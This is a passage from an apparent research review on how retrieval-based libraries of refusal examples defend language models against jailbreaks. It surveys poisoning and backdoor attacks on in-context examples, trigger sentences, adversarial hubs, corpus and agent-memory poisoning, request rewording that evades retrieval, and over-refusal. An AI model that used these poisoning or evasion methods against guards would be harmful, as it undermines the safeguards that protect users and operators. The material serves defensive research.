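The number of neighbors matters much more. Jia and colleagues used k = 5,000 on two collections of small images, where a unanimous vote would tolerate 2,499 poisoned examples. With k = 4, the standard setting of Safety Context Retrieval, a unanimous vote tolerates one, or two if ties count as refusals. In *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021), using more neighbors to classify handwritten digits made the classifier more robust but slightly less accurate when nobody was attacking.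 A prompt can also hold only a limited number of examples, so a defensive library cannot retrieve thousands of them to become safer.

Some systems choose k automatically by testing several values on the stored data, which gives an attacker another way to interfere. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) covers that step too. For a given input, its method first tries to prove that no allowed attack can change the label. If the proof fails, it searches for an attack that can.

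### Why the certificates do not carry over

A literal majority vote over a store that contains only refusals would refuse every request. Harmless requests get through because the language model reads the examples and judges whether they apply. The certificates cover vote counting but do not cover this judgment.

They also depend on a cap of one vote per entry, and nothing enforces that cap when a model reads all the entries together. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) proves an extreme case for a simplified one-layer network that learns from examples to predict a number. An attacker can make this network output any number by replacing any single example. The prediction adds up contributions from the examples, so if the others contribute 4 and the attacker wants −10, the replacement has to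 contribute −14. The network cannot discard such an outlier. The attacker can even choose an example whose input, or whose answer, looks ordinary.

That theorem does not apply directly to refusals, because a choice between refusing and complying cannot take arbitrarily large values. Anwar and colleagues also successfully attacked larger networks built like GPT-2 but trained only on this number task. Training on manipulated examples made those networks much more robust, even against attacks that altered more examples than the training attacks did. The limit on influence therefore depends on what a model has learned, and no general theorem gives that limit.

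A system can restore the cap by keeping the entries apart. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers questions from retrieved passages. When the model reads all the passages together, one malicious passage can control the answer. The researchers' system, RobustRAG, splits the passages into groups, gets a separate answer from each group, and combines the answers by counting keywords or averaging next-word probabilities. On one set of news questions, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and the researchers could certify 38% accuracy against a bounded number of planted passages. A model that read all the passages together answered 69% correctly but had no certified accuracy.

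An operator could adapt this to a defensive library by putting each of five retrieved examples into its own prompt, running the model on each, and taking a majority vote on whether to refuse. Refusal is a yes-or-no decision, so the results would be easier to combine than free text. One planted entry could spoil only one run, and the earlier count would apply again. However, each request would need five runs, each guided by only one example. The certificate would also cover only the store, not the user's request, which appears in all five prompts. A jailbreak that overcomes one refusal example would probably overcome most of the others.

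Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, avoid the repeated runs. Their program forms every combination of n texts out of the K retrieved ones and gives each combination an embedding. It then finds the smallest ball around one combination that contains more than half of them all, and passes on an average of the texts in the central combination. With ε planted texts, the guarantee requires most combinations to be clean:

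C(K − ε, n) > ½ · C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n texts from K. For K = 5 and n = 1, this is the familiar majority, and it tolerates two planted texts. For pairs, it tolerates only one, because one planted text leaves 6 of the 10 pairs clean and two leave 3.

On a question-answering test with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, the method held the attack success rate to 1% with 71% accuracy. But the proof only limits how far an embedding can move, and does not cover what the model then writes. That gap would be serious in a library that embeds only requests, because rewriting a stored response would leave the embedding unchanged.

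*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) argues for certifying that an attack cannot cause a specific harmful output, which is closer to what a guard's operator wants than proof that the output stays the same. Its method splits the training data among several models and combines their outputs, so it protects against poisoned training data but not a poisoned library.

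### Ambiguous examples and false refusals

A model can learn the wrong rule from a library that no one has tampered with. Suppose one entry pairs a refusal with a harmful request inside a table written in LaTeX, a typesetting language. That entry fits the rules "refuse harmful content" and "refuse LaTeX tables" equally well. Adding three more entries of the same kind would not help the model tell the two rules apart.

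Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, illustrate the problem with geography. "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" could mean capital or largest city, and the two readings disagree about the United States. "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul" rule out capitals. In a second paper, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, treat the model as a Bayesian reasoner that weighs candidate rules. For the intended rule t* and a rival t, N examples change the odds as follows:

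log odds after = log odds before + Σₙ log [p(yₙ | xₙ, t*) / p(yₙ | xₙ, t)]

When both rules predict the same answer, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the example adds nothing. Only examples on which the rules disagree change the odds, and the researchers call these examples "identifying".

The two test tasks were naming a sport associated with a country and naming a person associated with a company. The accuracies are for the larger of two Qwen models, which has 235 billion parameters.

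| Examples in prompt | Sport, ambiguous | Sport, identifying | Person, ambiguous | Person, identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.5% | 42.1% | 71.3% | 94.0% |
| 4 | 26.7% | 54.2% | 70.8% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 20.2% | 60.2% | 64.8% | 84.5% |

The identifying examples did better throughout. Tong and colleagues say the gap generally widens with more examples, but this holds for sports and not for people. The two pools of examples may also differ in more than ambiguity, since a country's traditional sport might be closer to the expected answers.

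Tong and colleagues' arithmetic test avoids that problem. They trained five small networks to infer from examples whether a rule was addition, subtraction or multiplication, with results taken modulo 17. The pair (0, 0) gives 0 under all three rules, so it can't identify the right one. The researchers varied the share of examples that could. With eight examples, the error was 45% when a quarter of them identified the rule and 6% when all did. With 64 examples, the errors were 4.8% and 0.3%. More examples helped, but the networks needed far fewer when every example identified the rule.

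The same arithmetic shows how a refusal-only library could cause false refusals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model under attack gives 90% weight to "answer everything", 9% to "refuse harmful content" and 1% to "refuse LaTeX tables", and that each rule predicts its own response with 95% probability. Each refusal of a harmful table is then 19 times more likely under either refusal rule than under "answer everything". Four such refusals practically eliminate "answer everything", but the other two rules keep their nine-to-one ratio. The weight on "refuse LaTeX tables" therefore rises from 1% to 10%, which makes the model more likely to refuse harmless tables.

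If a harmless LaTeX table with a helpful answer replaces one of the four refusals, the odds against the bad rule rise from 9:1 to 171:1, and its weight falls to about 0.6%. A plainly worded harmful request with a refusal could also help separate the rules, but similarity search would seldom retrieve it for a request inside a table. These results support designs that store harmless look-alikes beside attacks. The outcome also depends on the model's initial weight on the bad rule, which may help explain why measured false refusals vary so much between systems.

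The harmless entry changes the vote from four to none to three to one, which reduces by one the number of planted entries that a majority could absorb. An operator who adds contrasting entries to reduce false refusals may therefore make the library easier to poison.

Inconsistent wording can cause a related problem. Tong and colleagues gave the larger Qwen model examples of addition with the wrong operator sign. When every example used the multiplication sign, the model's confidence in the right answer settled as the number of examples grew. When the sign varied between examples, its confidence still fluctuated even with many examples in the prompt. A library with many authors could have this problem if each author labels entries differently, and a fixed template would prevent it.

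### How many entries would cover every attack

Coverage can be stated as a problem in geometry. Treat each possible attack as a point in the embedding space, and suppose that an entry works against every attack within distance r of it. The library is complete when every attack lies within r of some entry. If the attacks fill a ball of radius R in d dimensions, comparing volumes shows that the number of entries N must satisfy

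N ≥ (R / r)ᵈ

and a standard construction shows that (1 + 2R/r)ᵈ entries are enough. The exponent is what makes full coverage hard. With R only twice r, ten dimensions need at least 1,024 entries and twenty need over a million. A store of 50,000 could not cover sixteen dimensions, and embeddings often have thousands.

Real attacks don't fill the space, because most points in it don't correspond to sensible text. If attacks fall into m families, each a disguise that varies in only a few ways that matter, the library needs roughly m times as many entries as it would for one such family. For example, 40 families that each vary in three dimensions, with R equal to four times r, need between 2,560 and 29,160 entries. The 100 entries per new attack in Safety Context Retrieval would be reasonable under these conditions, but far too few if a disguise could vary in ten independent ways.

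The estimate also depends on whether attackers can keep producing new families. Twenty techniques form 190 pairs. If an entry for one technique also works against the pairs that include it, the library needs 20 families of entries. Otherwise it may need 210. New jailbreaks appear to recombine a limited set of techniques, which favors the smaller number. But an attacker can choose which attack to use, so a library that covers 99% of past attacks could fail every time against someone who has found the remaining 1%.

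More examples may not compensate for distance, either. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, derived an upper limit on the error of a simplified one-layer model when its tasks shift away from the expected ones. One term in that limit grows with the size of the shift, and it can be reduced only by using a larger model, not by adding examples to the prompt. The result is a worst case for number prediction, so it is at most a hint about jailbreaks.

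The covering argument assumes a value for the distance r, but the embeddings alone can't supply it because r depends on how the protected model responds to an entry. The movie-review experiment showed how much a search program's measure of similarity can differ from the model's. An operator would have to measure r by testing entries at increasing distances from an attack, and repeat the test after changing the model.

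## Experiments that alter the examples in the prompt

If a model weighs its examples by their similarity to the request, as the kernel-regression view suggests, altering a few of the nearest ones should change its answer. Researchers have tested this by editing the examples in prompts. Most of these experiments date from 2024 and used classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They did not involve defensive libraries or agent memories. Tests of safety behavior are fewer and more recent, and their results vary widely between models.

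### Swapped labels and irrelevant text

*Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2024) compared examples picked at random with examples chosen by similarity. The six tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, sorting questions by type and deciding whether one statement follows from another. Each prompt held eight labeled examples, and the main model was LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta. Three search programs chose the similar examples: BM25, which matches words, and SBERT and Instructor, which compare embeddings.

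Three of the seven attacks altered the request, for instance with typos or near-synonyms. Another three altered the examples, one by changing their wording and two by swapping their labels, so that a positive review might carry the label "negative". The seventh attack replaced half the store with unrelated sentences from news articles.

The study's attack success rate is a relative loss of accuracy:

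ASR = (accuracy without attack − accuracy under attack) / accuracy without attack

On one set of film reviews, for example, the model with SBERT's examples was right 95.2% of the time. Label swaps had a success rate of 99.6% and cut accuracy to 0.3%, while irrelevant text had a success rate of 6.1% and cut accuracy to 89.4%. Random guessing between the two labels would be right 50% of the time, so any success rate above about 47% means the model did worse than chance.

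The table gives the success rates averaged over the six tasks. Its first column of figures combines the three attacks on the request.

| How the examples were chosen | Altered request | Altered wording of examples | Swapped labels | Swapped labels, same balance | Half the store irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 59.0% | 24.1% | 88.8% | 59.8% | 4.0% |
| BM25 | 54.9% | 27.7% | 90.6% | 53.0% | 4.8% |
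| SBERT | 54.9% | 31.5% | 91.2% | 54.6% | 6.4% |
| Instructor | 54.1% | 31.3% | 88.9% | 56.4% | 5.2% |

Retrieval made the model harder to fool with an altered request. The best search program, Instructor, lowered the attack success rate by 4.87 percentage points. For altered examples, Yu and colleagues report that retrieval raised the success rate by 2%, but their figures vary by attack. The rate rose when the attacker changed the wording or swapped labels freely, but fell by 3 to 7 points when the swaps had to keep the number of each label the same.

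That exception probably arises because examples close to the same request often share a label, and if all eight have the same one, no swap can preserve the balance. In the question-sorting task, the model lost 41% of its accuracy under balanced swaps with random examples, but only 3% to 10% with retrieved ones. In the extreme case of a refusal-only library, every retrieved entry should contain a refusal, so a simple program could flag any that contains a compliant answer. That check does not work for a library that also stores harmless requests with helpful answers.

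Unrestricted label swaps reduced accuracy by about 90%, while filling half the store with irrelevant news sentences reduced it by about 5%. The search programs presumably left many of the news sentences unretrieved. But accuracy fell by only 4% with random selection, even though about half of the selected examples must have been irrelevant, so the model itself seems to ignore examples that don't resemble the task. Adding irrelevant text is therefore a weak way to poison a store, at least while enough relevant entries remain.

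The label swaps are close to a worst case. The attacking program altered the prompt after retrieval, one request at a time, with access to the correct answer, and could measure how each swap changed the model's probabilities. An attacker who plants entries in a library must do so before the request arrives. When Yu and colleagues reused attacks on models they had not been built for, most still reduced accuracy by 15% to 40%, but label swaps had less effect on models trained to follow instructions.

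### Adding attacked examples to the store

Yu and colleagues also propose a remedy, DARD (Demonstration Augmentation Retrieval Defences). They altered the requests in the training examples with the same three attacks, kept the versions that fooled the model, and stored them with their correct labels. When a request has been altered, the system can then retrieve a similarly altered example with its correct label. Safety Context Retrieval applies the same idea to jailbreaks.

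The researchers tested DARD on a single task, deciding whether one statement follows from another. They report that it lowered the attack success rate by 15 points, but this compares BM25 without the defense (74.1%) to SBERT with it (58.5%). Using SBERT in both cases, the rate fell by about 30 points, from 88.2%. It fell by about 11 points each for BM25 and Instructor. Fine-tuning the model on altered examples, which takes much more computation, resulted in a rate of 60.5%.

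These gains are probably larger than an operator would see. Yu and colleagues altered the training examples that the search had returned for the test questions, so the new entries were in the part of the store that the test would search. The test also used the same three attacks that had produced the new entries. It covered only altered requests, so it does not show whether DARD helps when someone has altered the store.

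At first, most of the entries DARD retrieved were variants of the same example, and both accuracy and robustness suffered. DARD now allows only one version of each example in a prompt. This limit should also apply to defensive libraries. Safety Context Retrieval stores many entries with the same disguise, so its search could easily fill a prompt with near-copies.

### Small changes in wording

An attacker may be able to poison examples without mislabeling them. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ICLPoison, which changes at most five words, characters or tokens in an example and leaves the label correct.

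ICLPoison builds on evidence that a model condenses the examples in its prompt into an internal representation of the task, made up of the numbers each layer computes for the prompt's last token. The attack searches for the small edit that shifts this representation most. It scores each edit by the layer that shifted least, so a high score means every layer shifted. The attacker needs an open model to compute the scores, but doesn't need to know which model will receive the examples, how many examples a prompt will contain or what users will ask.

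He et al. put five randomly chosen examples in each prompt. For the main test, they altered every example in the store. The table shows the resulting accuracy on two of their five tasks.

| Model | Task | No attack | Random labels | Synonyms | Changed characters | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Film reviews | 88.6% | 82.1% | 18.5% | 26.8% | 20.4% |
| Llama2-7B | News topics | 73.2% | 57.0% | 13.6% | 19.4% | 11.9% |
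| GPT-3.5 | Film reviews | 93.8% | 89.7% | 76.8% | 78.3% | 74.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | News topics | 85.6% | 80.7% | 76.2% | 73.8% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4 | Film reviews | 95.1% | 92.5% | 81.5% | 86.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4 | News topics | 90.4% | 87.3% | 83.2% | 83.1% | 84.7% |

Comparing random labels with the tailored swaps of Yu and colleagues shows how much the swaps depended on tailoring. On film reviews, random labels lowered Llama2-7B's accuracy by 6.5 points, while tailored swaps of randomly chosen examples left it at about 7%. Part of the difference is that, with only two possible labels, a random label is correct half the time.

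Llama2-7B's 18.5% accuracy on film reviews is surprisingly low, since guessing would give 50%. Either the edited examples led the model to reverse its answers, or its answers were no longer one of the two labels. He and colleagues don't say which. The difference would matter for a refusal example, because a model that reverses its answer complies with the harmful request, while one that produces nonsense is only unhelpful.

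GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically lost about 10 points. The researchers had no access to these models' internals and used edits made for Llama2-7B, so the loss may be smaller as much because the edits suited them poorly as because the models are more robust.

Assuming that every example is altered also favors the attacker. When He and colleagues altered 10% of the examples for Llama2-7B on film reviews, accuracy fell by a little over 7 points, and at 20% it fell by 15. With five random examples per prompt, 41% of prompts contain at least one altered example at the 10% rate, and 67% do at the 20% rate. This works out to an average loss of roughly 17 to 22 points across the affected prompts, most of which contain only one altered example. In a library searched by similarity, an attacker could raise the share of affected prompts by editing the entries nearest to a planned request.

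Rewriting the stored text removes some of these edits. After GPT-4 paraphrased the examples, accuracy on film reviews recovered from 20.4% to 80.2% when the edits had added tokens, but only from 18.5% to 52.1% when they had substituted synonyms. A synonym edit would probably leave an entry's embedding almost unchanged, so the search would still retrieve it. A reviewer who checked only that each harmful request had a refusal beside it would also approve the entry.

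### Correct labels with a hidden trigger

ICLPoison makes a model generally unreliable, which an operator might notice, whereas a backdoor stays inactive until a trigger appears in the input. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, built a backdoor without changing the model or mislabeling any examples. Their method, ICLAttack, adds an ordinary-looking sentence to some of the examples that already carry the attacker's target label. If the target is "negative", the sentence appears only in negative reviews. The model learns to associate the sentence with that label, and then classifies a positive review containing it as "negative". A second version uses a change in the prompt's format as the trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the user's text.

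Zhao and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class when the trigger is present. It averaged 95.0% over three tasks on OPT, a family of open models from Meta. On film reviews without the trigger, the version with the added sentence barely changed average accuracy, which was 91.7% compared with 91.3% without the attack. The attack also worked on larger models, with a success rate of 86.6% on Falcon-180B. With more than four poisoned examples, the success rate stayed above 90%.

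The attack's success depended heavily on the position of the sentence. On the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time when the sentence came at the end of each text, 36.2% when it came at the beginning and 19.8% when its position varied. A sentence at the end comes right before the label, so the model may be copying whatever followed the same words earlier, which is a shallower process than learning a rule about the trigger.

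Adding clean examples to the prompt lowered the average success rate on film reviews from 94.3% to 83.7%, but the effect varied widely between models. The rate fell from 85.2% to 52.8% on the largest of the five OPT models in that test and hardly changed on the 6.7-billion-parameter one.

The attacker in this study controls all the examples in the prompt, which is much more than most outsiders could manage. The request must also contain the trigger, which is hard to arrange when the victim is an ordinary user but easy when the target is a guard, because the attacker writes the request. If a library stores harmless requests with helpful answers, an attacker could contribute several that end in the same innocuous sentence, then add that sentence to a harmful request. Every stored entry would be correct, so checking entries one at a time would find nothing wrong. The shared sentence might also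 make the request more similar to the planted entries. Zhao and colleagues didn't test refusals or retrieval, so whether this would work on a safety-trained model is unknown.

### What labels can show about refusals

Classification is convenient because every answer is right or wrong and researchers can easily run thousands of tests. The experiments show that even small edits to examples can change a model's answers, and that an example with a correct label can still be unsafe. These findings concern how models process examples, and there is no obvious reason they would apply only to sentiment classification.

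The effects may differ in size between classification and the refusal of harmful requests. In a classification task, the examples partly define the task. If every positive review in the prompt is labeled "negative", following the examples is a reasonable interpretation of what the user wants. When Yu and colleagues gave students prompts with swapped labels, the students' accuracy also fell, by 25 points. Safety training gives a model a standard for harmful requests that contrary examples have to overcome. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, examples of compliance weakened GPT-4's refusals but did not remove them.

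Classification experiments can also miss failures that matter for a defense. An attack that lowers accuracy by 2% matters little in sorting film reviews, but if that 2% consists of harmful requests that an attacker can identify and repeat, the defense has failed against that attacker. Classification labels also have no equivalent of partial compliance or of a refusal that gives away the answer.

### Refusal examples and the instruction beside them

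Of the systems tested here, only GuardAgent has a defensive store. Xiang and colleagues removed its examples of finished checking code, along with the ready-made functions that the code normally calls. With GPT-4, GuardAgent's accuracy on 316 hospital cases fell from 98.7% to 90.8%, or about 25 more wrong decisions. The share of programs that ran at the first attempt fell from 100% to 90.8%. The examples and functions seem to have helped mainly with writing code that runs, which is a different task from persuading a model to refuse. Because the researchers removed both at once, it is unknown how much the examples alone contributed.

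Refusal examples interact with the instruction beside them. Wang and colleagues, whose contrasting results for role and task instructions appeared earlier, explain the contrast with two mechanisms. A role instruction gives the model an identity, and each refusal is further evidence for that identity, much as an identifying example shifts the odds between rules. A task instruction works only if the model attends to its words. If the instruction is L₀ tokens long and the examples add L_F tokens, they expect its share of the model's attention to shrink in proportion to

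L₀ / (L₀ + L_F)

An instruction of 30 tokens followed by 90 tokens of examples would get about a quarter of the attention.

The first mechanism is plausible, but the second doesn't fit the data well. If examples draw attention away from the instruction, they should weaken a role instruction as much as a task instruction of similar length, yet only the task instruction was consistently weakened. The longer refusals should also do more harm than the short exchanges about geography, but they did less. On Qwen-7B-Chat under the task instruction, the refusals lowered the share of safe responses by 13.6 points, and the geography exchanges lowered it by 21.2. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the refusals made almost no difference, while the geography exchanges lowered the share by 9.7 points. Wang and colleagues didn't measure attention and describe their explanations as hypotheses.

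The paper's averages for the two instructions are not directly comparable, because the role instruction average leaves out the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B and the task instruction average includes it. On the four ordinary models alone, refusal examples raised the share of safe responses by 2.2 points under the role instruction and lowered it by 6.9 under the task instruction, so the two instructions still differ when the same models are compared. Including the reasoning model turns the 2.2-point gain into a 0.9-point loss. On that model, refusal examples lowered the share of safe responses from 90.8% to 77.6% under the role instruction and from 77.4% to 61.5% under the task instruction. One model with 8 billion parameters is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, but many current models reason before they answer, and an operator who protects one should test whether refusal examples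 help.

### Refusals that spread to harmless requests

Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani (2026), in *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations*, measured how often adding examples to the prompt led a model to refuse harmless requests. They tested two versions of Llava-Med, an open model that answers questions about medical images. The harmful requests included using a scan for insurance fraud, and the harmless ones were ordinary clinical questions. Other language models wrote the examples, and the researchers picked them at random for each request, without a similarity search. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained words such as "sorry" or "illegal".

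| Refusal examples | ASR, version 1 | FRR, version 1 | ASR, version 1.5 | FRR, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.6% | 2.1% | 61.5% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 17.9% | 30.6% | 44.8% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 13.4% | 22.8% | 42.6% | 4.6% |
| 8 | 21.3% | 12.8% | 45.1% | 4.7% |
| 16 | 32.6% | 6.3% | 47.3% | 4.7% |

On version 1, two example refusals stopped most harmful requests but also made the model refuse nearly a third of harmless ones. Both effects weakened as more examples were added. Eight examples had the best combined F1 score in Choi and colleagues' tests, at 0.83, compared with 0.75 for two and 0.78 for sixteen. On version 1.5, which has a different underlying language model, the same examples did much less to stop harmful requests and caused almost no refusals of harmless ones.

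Surprisingly, the model refused less often with sixteen examples of refusals than with two. If each example added evidence for refusing, the larger set should have had the stronger effect. One possible reason is that seeing more harmful questions helps the model identify what they have in common, so it stops treating every clinical question as suspect. That would explain the fall in false refusals, but not why more harmful requests got through.

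Xue and colleagues also tested harmless examples in place of the refusals, a comparison missing from the original test of In-Context Defense. Two harmless examples left the attack success rate on version 1 at 74.9%, so the refusals themselves were responsible for the defense's effect there. On version 1.5, harmless examples lowered the rate from 61.5% to 56.8%, over a quarter of the reduction that two refusals achieved. The strong effect of neutral examples on Pangu-Embedded-7B therefore does not hold for every model.

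As a remedy, the researchers combined refusals with helpful answers to harmless questions. With four examples in the prompt, a higher proportion of refusals reduced attack success but increased false refusals. This supports storing harmless questions that look harmful, though choosing the examples at random made the test easier. For an alarming but innocent question, a similarity search would tend to retrieve the refusals that most resemble it, so the false refusal rate could be higher than the table suggests.

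### The same text as an example or as a document

The strongest recent test varied how a prompt presents harmful text. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models eight pieces of reckless advice about investing or extreme sports. They then asked unrelated questions, for instance about philosophy or the model's wishes, to see whether the bad advice would spread to other topics, which is known as emergent misalignment. In one condition, the advice appeared as question-and-answer demonstrations for the model to continue. In the other, the same answers appeared as documents to consult.

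On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the demonstrations produced misaligned answers 30 to 32 percentage points more often than the documents, which produced them less than 1% of the time. The effect vanished when the prompt labeled the exchanges as negative examples or as other people's cases, so the question-and-answer format alone did not cause it. When the prompt told the model to continue in the style of the documents, 54.3% of answers to a stricter set of questions were misaligned. The same instruction with harmless documents produced no misaligned answers. Misalignment therefore required both harmful content and a cue to continue it.

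Liu and colleagues found a smaller effect on Grok 4.1 than on Gemini, and none on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. On Gemini, the effect of the investment advice was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts as the model began to refuse. The effect of a harmful demonstration therefore depends on the model and the length of the prompt, and an operator who changes the underlying model may gain or lose a good deal of protection without changing the library.

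Another test used retrieval from a store in which half the documents were harmful. When the prompt presented the eight retrieved documents as neutral evidence, 1.0% of answers to investment questions and 2.6% of answers to sports questions were unsafe. With an instruction to continue in the documents' style, the rates rose to 18.8% and 54.5%. The spread to unrelated topics was weak in this test, at 4.5% for the investment documents, and not statistically significant.

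Neutral presentation may not remove every risk from retrieved text. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, found that even safe documents could make models less safe. A filter that removes only harmful content from stored text would keep such documents.

Defensive libraries usually present their entries in the riskier way, as behavior to imitate. Safety Context Retrieval labels each one a "Safe Example" for the model to follow, and DeepResearchGuard tells its guard to stay consistent with earlier decisions. If someone plants a compliant answer in such a library, the prompt will present it as behavior to imitate too. Liu and colleagues could stop the effect on Gemini with a system message, a high-priority instruction from the operator, that marked the inserted text as untrusted evidence. Misaligned answers fell from between 40% and 56% to none in 105. A defensive library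 can't simply adopt this fix, because it may also stop the model from imitating the refusals.

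## Experiments that manipulate the similarity search

In a searchable library, an altered example has no effect unless the search retrieves it for the prompt. An attacker can manipulate the search in two ways. In a store-side attack, the attacker plants an entry that ranks high for chosen requests, or for as many requests as possible. In a request-side attack, the attacker leaves the store unchanged and words a request so that the relevant defensive examples rank low, or harmless-looking ones rank high. Researchers have tested store-side attacks extensively, though on document collections and agent memories. Request-side attacks on a defensive library remain untested.

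### What the similarity score leaves out

The similarity score does not depend on who wrote an entry or whether its response is right. In a library that embeds only requests, as Safety Context Retrieval does, an entry that repeats a future request word for word gets the maximum score of 1. People who attack a guard write their own requests, so they know the wording in advance and can easily make a planted entry rank first. Getting the entry into the store is harder. The technically demanding attacks described below are for cases where someone else will write the request.

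The similarity score also mixes what a request asks for with how it is worded. Suppose an encoder builds each embedding from two independent parts, the disguise and the harmful topic, and the disguise makes up 80% of the squared length. Two requests with the same disguise and unrelated topics have a similarity of 0.8, while two with the same topic and unrelated disguises score 0.2. A long disguise around a short question could plausibly produce such a split. Weighting the disguise this heavily helps the defense when attackers reuse known disguises but hurts it when they change them.

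The five-entry example shows the effect if the library also holds two harmless requests with helpful answers, G and H. In the reworded version, the attacker surrounds the table with a long, innocent editing task but leaves the harmful question unchanged. The scores are again invented.

| Entry | Stored request | Stored response | Original request | Reworded request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harmful question hidden in a table | Refusal | 0.86 | 0.58 |
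| B | Harmful question hidden in program code | Refusal | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| C | Harmful question hidden in a story | Refusal | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| D | Plain harmful question, same topic | Refusal | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| E | Plain harmful question, different topic | Refusal | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| G | Harmless table to complete | Helpful answer | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| H | Harmless editing task | Helpful answer | 0.35 | 0.83 |

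With k = 3, the original request retrieves A, B and C. The reworded one retrieves H, G and C, so the model gets two helpful answers and one refusal. Entry A, the best match for the trick, misses third place by 0.02 and would have been retrieved if G and H were not in the library. The harmless entries reduce false refusals, but an evasive request can be worded to resemble them.

### Hubs

Some entries turn up in far more searches than others because they are *hubs*, points in a many-dimensional space that are among the nearest neighbors of unusually many other points. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) traces the concept to work by Radovanović and colleagues. Hubs occur naturally, but an attacker can also build one.

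The method follows from the formula for similarity. If all embeddings have length 1, a planted entry's average similarity to n requests is its dot product with the average of their embeddings, so the best planted entry points in the direction of that average. If the similarity between pairs of requests averages ρ, such an entry has an average similarity to the requests of

√(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

which approaches √ρ as n grows. For requests on one topic with ρ = 0.6, that is about 0.77, so the planted entry is closer to a typical request than the requests are to one another. For unrelated requests with ρ = 0.04, it is only 0.2. Hubs aimed at a single topic should therefore be much easier to build than hubs aimed at everything.

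Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, planted a hub in an image search collection by slightly altering one image using 100 random captions. The image then ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test captions. An average image in the 5,000-image collection would rank first for five captions, and the strongest natural hub did so for 102. Text hubs are harder to build because a program can adjust pixels in tiny steps but has to replace whole words.

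An operator could look for hubs by running many unrelated requests and counting how often the search returns each entry. With 50,000 entries, 100,000 test requests and k = 4, each entry would be returned eight times on average, so one returned thousands of times would stand out. This test could miss a hub aimed at one topic unless it included many requests on that topic. In the image experiments, existing techniques for reducing natural hubs also failed against topic-specific hubs.

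### Planted passages and planted memories

Four papers report the main experiments that manipulate a text store. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) and *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) added passages to large document collections. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) and *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added entries to agent memories. None of the four tested a defensive library.

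| Study | Store | Planted | How often the search returned planted text | Effect on answers or actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, five encoders | 2.7 million passages | 50 (0.002%) | In the top 20 for 19% to 99% of questions | Not measured |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif, nine encoders | 8.8 million passages | 10 (0.0001%) | In the top 10 for over half of questions on a topic, with six of the encoders | 35% of answers, in a separate chat test |
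| Chen and colleagues, AgentPoison | 700 to 23,000 entries | 2 to 20 (0.04% to 0.3%) | *All* retrieved entries planted in 81% of cases | 63% |
| Wang and colleagues, MemPoison | 2,000 entries | 1 (0.05%) | In first place for 79% to 98% of requests | 77% to 95% |

In the first study, a program replaced words in each passage to raise its average similarity to a group of sample questions. The choice of encoder mattered most. A single passage reached the top 20 for 84% of questions with Contriever, an encoder trained without labeled question-and-answer pairs, but for no questions with two other encoders. With 500 passages, under 0.02% of the collection, the rate was at least 50% for all five encoders. The passages were mostly gibberish. When Zhong and colleagues required each one to begin with a fixed piece of misinformation, the rate with Contriever fell from 84% to 12% for one passage and from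 98% to 60% for ten.

Contriever was vulnerable partly because these encoders ranked passages by dot product, which grows with the length of an embedding. A passage with a very long embedding could therefore rank high for almost any question. Capping embedding length cut the attack's success rate with 50 passages from 99.4% to 0.6%, while ordinary retrieval accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. Cosine similarity ignores embedding length, so a passage can't raise its rank this way.

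Later attacks also succeeded against cosine similarity. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) reports success rates 15 and 17 points above the earlier word-replacement method on one encoder, ANCE. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack, GASLITE, one planted passage ranked first every time with all nine encoders when the attacker knew the exact question. When the attacker knew only the topic, ten passages gave the results in the table. Against questions on any subject, 100 passages reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of questions with most encoders. Success fell as the range of targeted questions widened, as the √ρ formula predicts.

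The formula may also help explain why some encoders are easier to attack than others. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that the easier targets were encoders that give high similarities even to unrelated texts, a property called anisotropy. Wang and colleagues saw the same trend with MemPoison. A high ρ brings the planted entry closer to every request, but it also raises the scores of genuine entries, so the formula can only be part of the explanation. Both findings are correlations across a few encoders.

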